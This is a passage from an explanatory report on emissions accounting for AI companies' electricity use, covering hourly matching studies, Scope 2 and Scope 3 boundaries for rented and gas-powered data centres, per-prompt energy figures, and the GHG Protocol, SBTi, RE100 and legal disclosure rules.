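When grid connections are scarce, a corporate contract can end up deciding only whose project gets built. This is a problem for hourly buyers too, because they need more plants to meet the same demand. The Irish buyers would need 4.0 gigawatts for hourly matching and 1.3 gigawatts for annual matching, so hourly matching would take up about three times as much connection capacity unless several plants shared a connection. Hourly matching keeps its advantage best if the buyer adds batteries at existing solar farms or builds plants that run around the clock, such as geothermal.

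### Who paid for the research

Google, the best-known hourly buyer, gave grants for the Princeton study and Riepin's work, both of which favour hourly matching. The Princeton team also drew on a research consortium that receives gifts from GE, Google, ClearPath and Breakthrough Energy, and says it kept full editorial independence. Jesse Jenkins, a member of the team, disclosed stakes in a geothermal company and an energy storage company, and hourly matching could increase demand for such technologies. Meta, a founder of the Emissions First Partnership, paid for part of E3's report and reviewed it before publication, though E3 says the conclusions are its own.

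Funding does not explain the results very well. The Princeton team reports that annual matching is cheaper per tonne under a strong law, and that hourly matching can fail when buyers take unlimited surplus. E3 reports that annual purchases have no lasting effect without such a law, a finding that hurts the case of companies that rely on annual matching. The Princeton and Berlin teams published their code, so critics can rerun the models with different assumptions.

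The sponsors' preferences are easier to see in the emphasis. The Princeton paper leads with the case in which tax credits drive construction, while E3's first finding is the case in which state law does. When the two teams assume similar laws, their results for annual matching are close:

| Study and case | What determines how much clean power others build | Annual matching | Hourly matching |
|---|---|---|---|
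| Xu and colleagues, policies of the time | Profit, with federal tax credits | Almost no cut | Clear cut, unless buyers take unlimited surplus |
| Xu and colleagues, 80% clean power rule | Law | Real cut at $10 to $40 per tonne | Larger cut at $20 to $100 per tonne |
| Riepin and Brown | National targets, with purchases on top | Real cut | Larger cut once the score passes about 85% |
| E3, California's law | Law | Real cut | Same cut if buyers sell their surplus |
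| E3, no state law | Profit, with federal tax credits | Small cut, gone by 2035 | Larger cut, almost gone by 2035 |
| EPRI | Varies by region and policy | 13% to 38% of the hourly cut | Largest cut |
| Giovanniello and colleagues, new hydrogen demand | Profit, in competition with the buyer's plants | High emissions | Low emissions |
| Giovanniello and colleagues, new hydrogen demand | Fixed in advance, with the buyer's plants on top | Low emissions | Low emissions |

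## Rented data centres, on-site gas and labs that publish little

The modelling studies assume that the company buying clean power also uses it. But AI labs often rent computing from a cloud company. The cloud company may rent the building from a landlord, who may buy electricity from a utility or burn gas on site. These arrangements determine which company reports the emissions, in which scope, and whether certificates can reduce the reported figure.

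### Who reports the power for a rented server

Companies can set the boundary of an emissions inventory in several ways. Alphabet uses operational control, counting the sites and equipment whose operation it directs. Under this approach, if a lab rents servers that a cloud company runs in its own building, the electricity counts as the cloud company's Scope 2. The lab's share of the emissions goes in its Scope 3 because it has bought a service. If the lab instead rents space and installs its own servers (colocation), the electricity for those servers normally counts as the lab's Scope 2, although the landlord still runs the cooling.

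According to the schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed, Alphabet counts electricity for Google's computing equipment in leased data centres under Scope 2, but puts cooling and other overhead at colocation sites in Scope 3, under "upstream leased assets". That category came to 555,000 tonnes in 2025. Moving it into Scope 2 would raise Alphabet's market-based figure by a fifth. At the average emission rate of Google's grids, it represents about 1.6 TWh of electricity. Google's 100% renewable claim probably doesn't have to cover that electricity.

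Microsoft leases a large share of its data centres. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) reports that the data centres Microsoft owns used about 43% of the company's 37.0 TWh of electricity in fiscal 2025, or 16 TWh. The other 21 TWh went to leased data centres, offices and everything else. Microsoft includes that electricity in its own total, but its list of electricity use by metropolitan area leaves out the sites it leases from wholesale providers, and it is leasing more from them.

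The choice of scope could matter much more for labs. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*, point out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and could classify the emissions as Scope 3. A lab could then report little more than its offices' emissions in Scopes 1 and 2 while its models used several terawatt-hours of electricity in other companies' data centres. The classification also affects what a lab must report in California, because a federal appeals court let the state's Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead in November 2026 but halted Scope 3 reporting (Mirza, 2026, *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision*).

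Data centres built for a single lab are harder to classify. Anthropic has announced a $50 billion investment in sites in Texas and New York, which it is building with the infrastructure company Fluidstack for its own workloads. Under the operational control approach, the electricity belongs in Anthropic's Scope 2 if Anthropic directs how the buildings and machines run, but it could fall in Fluidstack's if Fluidstack does, even though Anthropic is the only user.

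Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* makes a similar distinction in a pledge about other customers' bills. The company commits directly where it develops data centres with partners, but for capacity it leases in existing data centres, it is "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. A clean energy pledge limited in the same way could leave out much of a lab's computing.

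### One megawatt-hour behind two claims

Suppose a lab's rented servers use 100 MWh on a grid that emits an average of 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. The cloud company retires certificates for 100 MWh of wind power, so it reports zero market-based emissions instead of 40 tonnes. It passes this figure to the lab, which uses it in its Scope 3 emissions. Both companies can say that wind power matched the servers' electricity, although the lab bought no certificates.

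The Greenhouse Gas Protocol allows this, for the same reason that one tonne can be Scope 1 for a power plant and Scope 2 for its customer. If both companies would have reported the 40 tonnes, both can report zero instead. But adding the two claims together would wrongly suggest that 200 MWh of wind power was involved. It would also be wrong for each company to take full credit for the effect on the grid, because if the purchase avoided 40 tonnes, it avoided them only once.

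A cloud provider can also promise more clean power than it has. Suppose it holds certificates for 100 MWh and serves two labs that use 100 MWh each. It can assign 50 MWh to each lab, or all 100 to a lab that pays extra. But if it tells one lab that wind covers all its use and gives the other the company-wide average of 50%, the labs will together claim 150 MWh. Neither lab could detect this from its own figures, so an auditor would have to check how the provider had divided its certificates among all its customers.

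Alphabet, too, uses suppliers' market-based Scope 2 figures, where they are available and valid, to calculate the emissions from its servers and other hardware. A chip supplier that buys cheap certificates from an old dam can therefore lower Alphabet's reported Scope 3 emissions without changing anything on the grid. The effect is limited for now, because Alphabet calculates only about 7% of its capital goods emissions using data from companies in its supply chain.

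### What OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral have published

According to Raimonde and Maxwell, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions, made a net-zero pledge or published a sustainability report by August 2026. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) reported in mid-November that neither had issued a carbon report before California's first deadline the previous week, though both had said they were preparing for it. They may have produced their first Scope 1 and 2 figures for the deadline, but it is unclear whether the public can see them.

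OpenAI says it has a sustainability steering committee, and it has promised to limit water use and protect ecosystems around its Stargate data centres. Its best-known energy figure comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.34 watt-hours (Wh). Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, object that he did not explain what the number includes. Even if correct, the figure does not give OpenAI's total electricity use or show which power plants supplied it. A billion such prompts a day would use 0.12 TWh a year, excluding training.

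Joshi (2026), a critic of the AI industry's climate record, says in the briefing *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* that Anthropic has never disclosed any energy or emissions data. According to Joshi, the company says in its commitments to communities near its data centres that natural gas will supply much of the new power and that it is considering renewables. It also promises to invest in carbon removal to "help address emissions".

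Anthropic joined Frontier, a group of companies that buys carbon removal, in June 2026. *Frontier Climate adds Anthropic to buyers group, makes new financing pledge* (Johnson, 2026) reports $915 million in new commitments to the group. At an assumed $200 per tonne, that would pay for removing about 4.6 Mt of carbon dioxide in total. Such purchases may take carbon dioxide out of the air, but, like offsets, they do not reduce a company's reported Scope 1 or 2 emissions.

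xAI is now part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. Raimonde and Maxwell report that SpaceX's filing for its own share offering did not address emissions, and that the company did not answer their questions. What the public knows about the power behind its Grok models comes largely from regulators, local opponents and journalists.

The French lab Mistral has published a peer-reviewed life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model, which it produced with the French environment agency ADEME and the consultancy Carbone 4. A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects from manufacturing through use. According to Elsworth and colleagues' summary, a typical 400-token response (roughly 300 words) emits 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent and consumes 45 millilitres of water. Mistral put total emissions from training the model and 18 months of use at 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.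 The assessment is more useful than an energy figure published without a method, but it covers one model from 2024 and is not an annual inventory of the company's emissions.

Without inventories, outsiders have to estimate emissions from announced deals. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's computing commitments that the company could emit 32 Mt in 2028. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, that would mean using 80 TWh of electricity, more than twice what Microsoft used in fiscal 2025. Joshi estimates nearly 20 Mt a year for Anthropic's upcoming data centre projects. Some of the gap may come from what each estimate covers. Both are projections that depend on companies building the sites as announced, so they can't replace measured data.

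The accounts of Google, Microsoft and Amazon have the flaws described earlier, but they include location-based figures, which show the companies' electricity emissions before renewable purchases are counted. A lab that makes no renewable claims avoids overstating its clean energy, but gives the public less information.

### Gas plants built for data centres

When a company buys power from a gas plant, the emissions count towards its Scope 2, where certificates can reduce the market-based figure to zero. If it operates the plant itself, they count towards its Scope 1, which certificates cannot reduce.

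Suppose a 100 MW gas plant runs all year to supply a data centre and emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, or about 350,000 tonnes in total. A data centre company runs the servers and buys wind certificates for all the electricity it purchases. A lab rents the servers and uses the data centre company's market-based figures for its Scope 3. The tonnes they report depend on who operates the gas plant:

| Gas plant's operator | Data centre company, Scope 1 + market-based Scope 2 | Lab, Scope 1 + market-based Scope 2 | Lab, Scope 3 from rented servers |
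|---|---|---|---|
| A separate power company | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The data centre company | 350,000 | 0 | 350,000 |
| The lab | 0 | 350,000 | 0 |

The plant emits the same amount in all three cases. In the first, the power company reports 350,000 tonnes as Scope 1 emissions, but the other two companies' market-based accounts would include none of them. The data centre company's location-based figure would still include emissions from the electricity.

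If Google operated a plant this size, Alphabet's Scope 1 emissions, which were 86,100 tonnes in 2025, would be five times as high. But gas burned on site does not always count as Scope 1. Alphabet reports gas burned at facilities it owns in Scope 1 and gas burned at facilities it leases in Scope 2. Certificates cover electricity, so they should not cancel emissions from gas that a landlord burns for heat. If the landlord uses the gas to generate electricity and sells that to the tenant, the tenant could try to cover it with certificates.

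Actual projects differ in who operates the gas plant and who uses the computing:

- **xAI in Memphis.** In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department issued an air permit for 15 gas turbines, with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts, at the company's Colossus data centre. Running constantly at 0.5 tonnes per MWh, they would emit about 1.1 Mt a year. In August 2026, Raimonde and Maxwell reported that some of the turbines at the Colossus sites in the Memphis area still lacked clean air permits. If SpaceXAI operates the turbines, the emissions are its Scope 1. Anthropic pays billions of dollars to use computing capacity there, so its share would be Scope 3.
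- **Meta in Louisiana.** In August 2025 the state's Public Service Commission approved three gas plants totalling about 2.26 gigawatts, which the utility Entergy proposed to build to serve Meta's data centre in Richland Parish. At 70% of capacity and 0.4 tonnes per MWh, they would emit about 5.5 Mt a year. Those emissions are Entergy's Scope 1, as in the first row of the table, so Meta could still report zero market-based emissions from the electricity.
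- **Stargate in Abilene, Texas.** Permit filings from 2025 describe a gas plant of about 360 megawatts on the campus that the developer Crusoe built. Oracle leases the data centres and OpenAI uses the computing, so a tonne from the plant could pass through two other companies' accounts before it reached OpenAI's Scope 3.

Anthropic may end up closer to the last row of the table. Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026) cites the company's prospectus as saying that some planned data centres will have their own gas-fired power plants. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the fuel costs at some of them, according to an amended filing of 2 November. The filing does not settle whose Scope 1 will include the emissions, because paying for fuel does not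 make Anthropic the operator.

*Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR, a Texas firm. The account relies on the Financial Times' reporting, and EconoTimes notes that the adviser on the transaction did not name the buyer. Joshi estimates that the generators would emit about 6 Mt a year, which matches 1.7 gigawatts running constantly at full output and emitting 0.4 tonnes per MWh. If some of the units were spares and the fleet averaged 70% of capacity, the figure would be 4.2 Mt, still more than the market-based Scope 2 total that any of Google, Microsoft or Amazon reported for its latest year.

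### The rise in contracts for fossil power

Better Data Center Project counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres in the US, which could power 65% of American homes. It estimates that renewable sources will supply less than 20% of the energy from projects with dedicated power by 2032. Developers often announce plants they never build, so the capacity figure is better evidence of what companies are seeking than of future emissions. Joshi's briefing also reports a shift towards fossil fuels in applications to connect power plants to the US grid, with fossil plants rising from 26% of the potential generation in the queue in August 2024 to 51% two years later.

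Companies choose gas partly for speed. Anthropic's community commitments say gas plants can start operating quickly and follow changes in demand. S&P Global argues that renewables are faster to bring online. Both could be right, because a developer may build a solar farm quickly but still need a grid connection, batteries or another power source to run a data centre at night.

Large technology companies are still signing clean energy contracts. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed for 16.8 gigawatts of renewables in 2025, about four-fifths of the corporate total. In the same article, Caileen Gamache, a lawyer who negotiates power contracts, says she has seen "a marked increase in fossil-fuel PPAs". She expects companies may sign more virtual PPAs to compensate.

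A gas-powered data centre can look clean in a market-based account if the company using it also buys wind power. For example, the company might buy 100 MWh from a gas plant, causing 40 tonnes of emissions, and sign a virtual PPA for 100 MWh of wind power elsewhere in the same market. Its market-based Scope 2 figure would be zero. The emissions the company causes are easier to calculate because the plant supplying the data centre is known, but the emissions it avoids still depend on whether the wind farm is additional.

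### Google's figure for a single prompt

The choice between market-based and location-based accounting also affects claims about individual AI products. Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, measured the energy used to answer text prompts in its Gemini app in May 2025. They recorded the power drawn by the machines assigned to Gemini and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median prompt used 0.24 Wh:

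| Part of the system | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for use | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |

Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. Published estimates often use a similarly narrow boundary, so Google's broader one is an improvement. It still excludes training, the user's device and the network outside Google's data centres.

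To turn energy into emissions, Google used its market-based rate for 2024, which was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. It then added about 0.010 grams, mostly for manufacturing the hardware. The paper also gives Google's location-based rate of 345 grams, so the result is easy to recalculate:

- Market-based: 0.00024 kWh × 94 + 0.010 = 0.033 grams, which Google rounds to 0.03.
- Location-based: 0.00024 kWh × 345 + 0.010 = 0.093 grams.

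Google's clean energy purchases therefore lower the reported footprint of a prompt by almost two-thirds. Neither figure is an estimate of the emissions caused by an additional prompt, which would be about 0.15 grams at Holland and colleagues' short-run marginal rate for the US.

A single worldwide rate also hides large regional differences. Google's 2025 accounts imply a market-based emissions rate of about 24 grams per kilowatt-hour in North America and 418 in Asia-Pacific. Electricity for an identical prompt would count for 17 times as many emissions in Asia-Pacific, compared with only about 1.4 times as many using location-based rates. Most of the market-based gap comes from where Google can buy and count certificates.

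Google also says the carbon footprint of the median prompt fell by a factor of 44 in a year. This claim depends much less on certificates. Energy per prompt fell by a factor of 33, mainly because of better models and software, while the market-based emission rate fell from 135 to 94 grams. At the location-based rates of 366 and 345 grams, the footprint would still have fallen by a factor of about 35.

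The median is a poor guide to Gemini's total emissions. Elsworth and colleagues chose it because a small share of prompts uses far more energy than the rest. If nine prompts use 0.24 Wh each and the tenth uses 10 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is about 1.2 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss about four-fifths of the energy in this example. Altman's 0.34 Wh is an average, so it cannot be compared directly with Google's median.

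Mistral's 1.14 grams per response is about 35 times Google's market-based figure and 12 times its location-based one. The 12-fold gap could reflect different models, longer responses or a wider boundary, and does not show that Google's electricity is cleaner. *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a page that accompanies Google's 2026 environmental report, still uses the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025. It notes that nobody has independently verified the estimates and that the energy per prompt may change as models and users' habits change. An AI agent may now make thousands of model calls while working for hours on a software project, and the energy used by a median text prompt in 2025 is a poor guide to the energy used by those calls.

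## What the disclosure rules require and what is proposed

Much of what AI companies publish about their electricity is voluntary. Laws and target schemes that require figures usually use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's methods, so a change to the Protocol affects many reports besides those of companies that follow it by choice.

The current *Scope 2 Guidance*, from 2015, tells companies to match certificates to the time of their electricity consumption "as closely as possible" and to buy them in the "same market". According to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, companies have generally taken this to allow any certificate from the same year and anywhere in a market as large as the EU, or the US and Canada together.

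### The proposal of October 2025

A working group of about 45 experts spent two years drafting stricter rules, which the GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board released for comment in October 2025. GHG Protocol's *Public Consultation* (2025) would keep both Scope 2 figures but change how companies calculate them.

In the market-based figure, a large user could count a certificate only against electricity it used in the same hour the certified electricity was generated. A company with monthly or annual certificates instead of granular ones could spread them over the hours using a production profile, which shows when that type of plant typically generates. Companies without hourly meters could estimate their own hourly use in a similar way. The crudest profile allowed assumes equal use in every hour, which would be wrong for an office but nearly right for a data centre that runs day and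 night.

The clean power would also have to be deliverable. In Europe, it would normally have to come from the buyer's own electricity price zone, and some countries have several zones. For the US, the consultation offered three possible maps of delivery areas, one of them taken from the hydrogen tax credit rules. Certificates from a neighbouring area could still count in any hour when the buyer's local price was less than 5% above the price at the plant. If power costs $40 per MWh at a wind farm and $41 at the data centre, the lines between them probably have spare capacity, and the certificate would count for that hour. If it costs $60 at the data centre, the lines are probably full, and the certificate would not count.

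Another new rule covers "standard supply service", which is power that customers have to pay for through regulated bills or legal mandates. Examples are a monopoly utility's own dam, a publicly owned plant, and a wind farm that a utility supports to meet a state quota. Each customer could claim a share in proportion to its electricity use, and nobody could sell the unclaimed shares to another company. If such clean plants supply 20% of a region's power, a company could count 20% of its use as clean. To report zero emissions, it would have to contract for clean power to cover the other 80%.

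This would stop a utility from assigning a dam that all its customers pay for to one corporate buyer. But it would not exclude every old plant. Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna nuclear plant would probably still count, because the plant sells its power in a competitive market.

The proposal would also stop companies from using grid averages for uncovered electricity. They would have to use a residual mix that excludes claimed power and standard supply, or the emission rate of fossil plants alone where no such mix exists. This could raise reported emissions considerably in Asia. Google used about 3.8 TWh there in 2025 without matching renewable purchases, and its market-based emissions of 1.88 Mt imply a rate of about 0.49 tonnes per MWh. At an assumed fossil rate of 0.7 tonnes per MWh, the same electricity would count as 2.7 Mt.

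The data centre from the earlier example, which draws 100 MW around the clock and buys 300 MW of solar power for eight hours a day, shows how these rules combine. Suppose that clean standard supply provides 20% of the region's power in every hour, fossil plants emit 0.5 tonnes per MWh, and no residual mix exists:

| Electricity used in a day | Amount | Market-based emissions now | Under the proposal |
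|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny hours, covered by the solar farm | 800 MWh | 0 t | 0 t |
| Other hours, share of clean standard supply | 320 MWh | 0 t | 0 t |
| Other hours, remainder | 1,280 MWh | 0 t | 640 t |

The company would go from reporting nothing to reporting 640 tonnes a day, although neither its purchases nor its effect on the grid had changed.

For the location-based figure, companies would have to use the most precise emission rate that is free, public and credible and that fits their own data. A local annual rate would rank above a national hourly one. If a free local rate existed, a data centre in a part of the grid with little clean power could no longer use the cleaner average of a wider region.

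Companies that use less than a set amount of electricity in a grid area could keep annual matching, though the deliverability rule would still apply to them. The consultation suggested a limit of 5, 10 or 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year. A steady load of 5.7 MW uses 50 GWh a year, so almost any large AI data centre would exceed even the highest limit.

The clause for existing contracts could matter more to the largest buyers. It would let long-term contracts signed under the 2015 rules keep counting even if they failed the new tests. The consultation left open whether the cut-off would be the day the standard is published or the later day it takes effect. Without a time limit, a 20-year contract signed in 2028 could count under those rules until 2048.

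Such a clause would also need limits on how companies use the old contracts. Suppose a company has 1,000 MWh of Texan wind power that it may apply to any hour and place. It would save the most money by applying all of it to windless nights in Virginia and buying cheap solar for the days. One option in the consultation would prevent this by spreading old contracts evenly over all the company's hours and regions. Another would drop the clause and, after advance notice, apply the new rules to every contract from a single date.

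The proposal does not require a plant to be new or a purchase to have changed anything. A privately owned dam that has run for 80 years could therefore supply valid certificates for every hour of the year.

### What the respondents wanted

The consultation closed in January 2026 with nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports ratings from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 counted as support and 1 and 2 as low or no support:

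| Respondents | Hourly matching: support | Hourly matching: low or none | Deliverability: support | Deliverability: low or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22% | 70% | 30% | 59% |
| Companies | 12% | 82% | 19% | 71% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 26% | 62% | 29% | 61% |
| Academia and research | 48% | 45% | 46% | 39% |
| Non-profit groups | 49% | 45% | 55% | 36% |
| Government institutions | 21% | 71% | 73% | 0% |
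| Data and software providers | 81% | 19% | 80% | 15% |

Companies, which would bear the cost of the new rules, sent about 43% of all responses. Software providers, the most enthusiastic group, would sell the tools for complying with the rules. Companies alone do not account for the low support for hourly matching, which by a rough calculation rises only to 31% when their responses are left out.

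Exemptions were much more popular, with 76% in favour, and most respondents who named a limit chose 50 GWh. Some supporters opposed compulsory hourly matching and wanted exemptions only to soften it.

The Protocol says a consultation is not a vote. Its chief executive, Tim Mohin, told Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". That may be true of their general aims, but not of their ratings of hourly matching or deliverability.

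### Less buying or better buying

The companies' main objection is that strict rules would reduce purchases. In April 2026, more than 60 companies, including Apple and Amazon, asked for some of the stricter parts to be optional. In Trellis' *What's next for new rules on power supply emissions*, Apple's energy director, Bob Redlinger, proposes judging any rule by whether it gets more clean energy onto the grid. By that test, he says, the current rules "have been very successful". The article cites a Clean Energy Buyers Association estimate that companies' contracts since 2014 have added, or will add, close to 128 gigawatts to the American grid.

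Redlinger's test is sensible, but the 128 gigawatts figure does not show that the current rules pass it. The figure counts projects with corporate contracts, including any that would have found another buyer.

Opponents of the deliverability rule argue that it could deter companies whose electricity use is spread across many grid areas from contracting with new projects. Suppose a retailer uses 20 GWh a year in each of 15 grid areas. Its combined 300 GWh would justify a contract for the whole output of a new wind farm. If only the 20 GWh in the farm's own area counted, the retailer might buy unbundled certificates in each area instead. Three-quarters of those who gave deliverability low ratings feared such a shift to unbundled certificates. The argument is weaker for AI companies because their demand can be concentrated in one area. Microsoft's data centres around Boydton, Virginia, for example,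 use ten times that wind farm's output.

EKOenergy (2025), an ecolabel for renewable power, proposed in a position paper that finer matching be optional. That would avoid the costs that opponents fear, but a company could then pick whichever method gave the lower figure. The owner of the data centre above would have no reason to report 640 tonnes when it could report zero.

Supporters of the proposal reply that more purchases may not mean more clean power. GHG Protocol points to studies in which companies in places where renewables were already competitive met their targets under loose rules but contributed little to decarbonisation. Among supporters of hourly matching who gave reasons, 96% said it better reflects how grids work and prevents claims such as using solar power at night. Others mentioned Norway, whose certificate exports to the rest of Europe far exceed the power its cables could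 carry.

A few respondents objected that the proposal was too weak. They noted that research finds large emissions cuts when hourly matching and deliverability are combined with a requirement for new plants, which the proposal lacked. This is a serious gap because nearly all the modelling results that support hourly matching assume that buyers pay for new plants, which makes them much weaker evidence for a rule that accepts certificates from old dams.

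### Two figures instead of one

The Independent Standards Board discussed the responses on 14 July 2026. According to GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a summary of the meeting, staff had grouped the responses under two theories. Under "Three Pillars", clean power must come from new capacity and match the buyer's use in time and place, so that purchases fund plants that generate where and when the buyer needs power. Under "Market Expansion", annual matching and wide geographic boundaries keep buying easy and bring in more money.

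Staff suggested a separate market-based figure for each theory, with different claims attached to each figure. In an informal poll, a large majority of the board supported developing both figures, though the summary records no formal decision. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) nevertheless describes developing both as the direction the board set, and the working group is now working out the details.

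A figure based on the Three Pillars could make a plant's age matter in Scope 2 for the first time. It would be stricter than the proposal that most respondents rated poorly. For the data centre with the solar contract, the Three Pillars figure would be about 640 tonnes if the farm counted as new, while the Market Expansion figure would be zero.

The board has not decided whether companies would have to publish both figures. Its options are to require both, make both optional, or require only one. If both were optional, a company could publish the zero and leave out the 640 tonnes, and readers would learn no more than they do now.

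In July 2026 the Protocol announced that it would merge its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). GHG Protocol (2026) now expects a second consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard in the last quarter of 2028, about a year later than planned. Companies are then likely to get several years to adapt, so sustainability reports will probably follow the 2015 rules until at least the end of the decade.

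### A separate statement for effects on emissions

The Protocol is also developing a way to report how a company's actions affect total emissions. A company would publish separate statements of its physical emissions, its market-based emissions and the estimated impact of its actions. There was broad support for the market-based and impact statements, according to the board's July summary.

For electricity, the impact statement would use consequential accounting. A company would estimate a wind farm's effect on emissions from the farm's output and the marginal emission rate of the grid it supplies, wherever that grid is. Members of the Emissions First Partnership could use the statement to report projects in India or West Virginia that serve none of their own data centres.

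Slides from GHG Protocol list how to weight build and operating margins among the open questions. On the small grid described earlier, changing that weight moved one data centre's calculated emissions from 18 to 34 tonnes an hour. If each company could choose its own weight, their impact statements would be hard to compare.

Additionality is also unsettled. The separate consultation on these methods asked about the nine tests mentioned earlier but did not adopt any of them.

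A weakness of any pass-or-fail test is that it sets *a*, the additional share of the output in the net-change formula, at either 0 or 1. If the solar farm with two bidders passed, its buyer could claim all the avoided emissions, even though the farm would have opened anyway.

Keeping the statements separate would limit the damage from such errors, because a company that overstated its avoided emissions would mislead readers of the impact statement but its inventory would be unaffected. Until the new standard is ready, GHG Protocol advises companies that want to report impacts to do so "without netting between categories". The Emissions First Partnership's original formula, which subtracts avoided emissions from induced ones to get a Scope 2 total, would conflict with that advice.

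### SBTi and RE100

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which certifies corporate climate targets, has moved faster, publishing the final text of version 2 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard in June 2026 (Holder 2026, *'We think this is the sweet spot'*). The new requirements will make major energy users disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour (Wright 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*). Trellis reports that hourly matching itself remains optional for now.

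A company could therefore still claim to match all its electricity over a year, but a large user would also have to publish its hourly match. For the data centre with the solar contract, a strictly calculated hourly match of 33% would appear beside the annual claim of 100%. In *Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?*, Holder (2026) suggests the rules could significantly change how companies talk about their climate action.

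The requirement applies only to companies that want SBTi's approval. SBTi removed Amazon's commitment from its list in 2023 after the company missed a deadline to submit its targets.

RE100, a group of companies that have promised to use only renewable electricity, already limits the age of the plants its members buy from. Since 2024, members have generally had to buy from plants that opened or were rebuilt within the past 15 years, though they may get up to 15% of their electricity from older ones. Plants that a company owns are also exempt, as are contracts in which it was the plant's first buyer.

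An 80-year-old dam would fail this test, but a company could still use a good deal of old hydropower under the 15% allowance. Google's contract for the Holtwood and Safe Harbor dams, for example, would supply about 5% of its electricity. A 14-year-old wind farm that has paid off its loans would also pass the test, even though buying its certificates today is unlikely to add any generation.

RE100 requires members to buy renewable electricity in the market where they use it. It treats the US and Canada as one market, so a wind farm in Texas can cover a data centre in Virginia. In Europe it requires a grid connection between the countries involved, so users on the mainland can't count Icelandic certificates, because no power cable links Iceland to the continent. Norwegian certificates still qualify. RE100 doesn't require hourly matching.

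### What the law requires now

IFRS S2, a climate reporting standard written for investors, applies only where governments adopt it. Australia has adopted its own version for large companies. The standard requires a location-based Scope 2 figure and any information about contracts that readers need to understand it. It does not require a market-based figure. If Amazon reported under these rules, its required Scope 2 figure for 2025 would be the 21.82 Mt it gives in a footnote, instead of the 3.74 Mt in its main table.

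The UK's Financial Reporting Council notes that IFRS S2 and the draft British version require companies to use the Protocol's 2004 Corporate Standard but do not mention the *Scope 2 Guidance*. Revising the guidance would therefore not automatically change what those standards require. The planned merger of the Protocol's standards into one document may force regulators to decide which parts to adopt.

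The US has no comparable federal rule in force. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted one in 2024, suspended it when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court in 2025.

California's SB 253 fills part of the gap. It covers American companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion, including the largest AI companies. They have to follow the Protocol's standards and guidance, so they should report both Scope 2 figures. The law allows fines of up to $500,000 a year.

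SB 253 does not require companies to publish their electricity use, their contracts or the origin of their certificates. Because its Scope 3 rules are halted in court, it also requires little disclosure from labs that rent their servers.

The EU requires more detail. Under reporting standards adopted in 2023, companies must disclose their Scope 2 emissions by both methods, their total energy use, and the share and types of their energy contracts, including whether certificates were bundled or unbundled. This would show how much a company relied on unbundled certificates, the cheapest kind of purchase. But in late 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, and American parent companies with large European sales are not due to report until after the 2028 financial year.

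The EU also requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each site's energy and water use every year. They must separately report how much of their renewable electricity is covered by guarantees of origin, how much comes from PPAs and how much is generated on site. These figures are closer to what an outsider needs than anything in California's law, but the EU keeps each site's figures confidential and publishes only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole.

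Marketing law covers what companies say about these figures. The US Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides, last revised in 2012, advise companies not to make unqualified renewable energy claims if fossil fuels supplied any of the power, unless they have matched that power with certificates. The guides also treat a company's claim to use solar power from its rooftop panels as deceptive if it has sold all the certificates for that power.

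The guides are not themselves binding, but the Commission uses them to decide whether a claim is deceptive and therefore illegal. In California, complying with them is a defence under the state's environmental advertising law. For renewable energy claims, the guides include no test of the plant's age, its grid, the hour of generation or additionality. A company with enough valid certificates therefore runs little risk under the guides if the rest of its wording is accurate.

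An EU consumer law that took effect in September 2026 bans vague claims such as "climate friendly" unless a company can show recognised excellent performance. It also bans claims that a product is climate neutral because of offsets. But the ban on vague claims does not cover specific ones, and the law's introduction gives the example of a statement that all the energy used to make some packaging is renewable. Other rules against misleading consumers still apply to such a statement.

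### Hydrogen rules as a precedent

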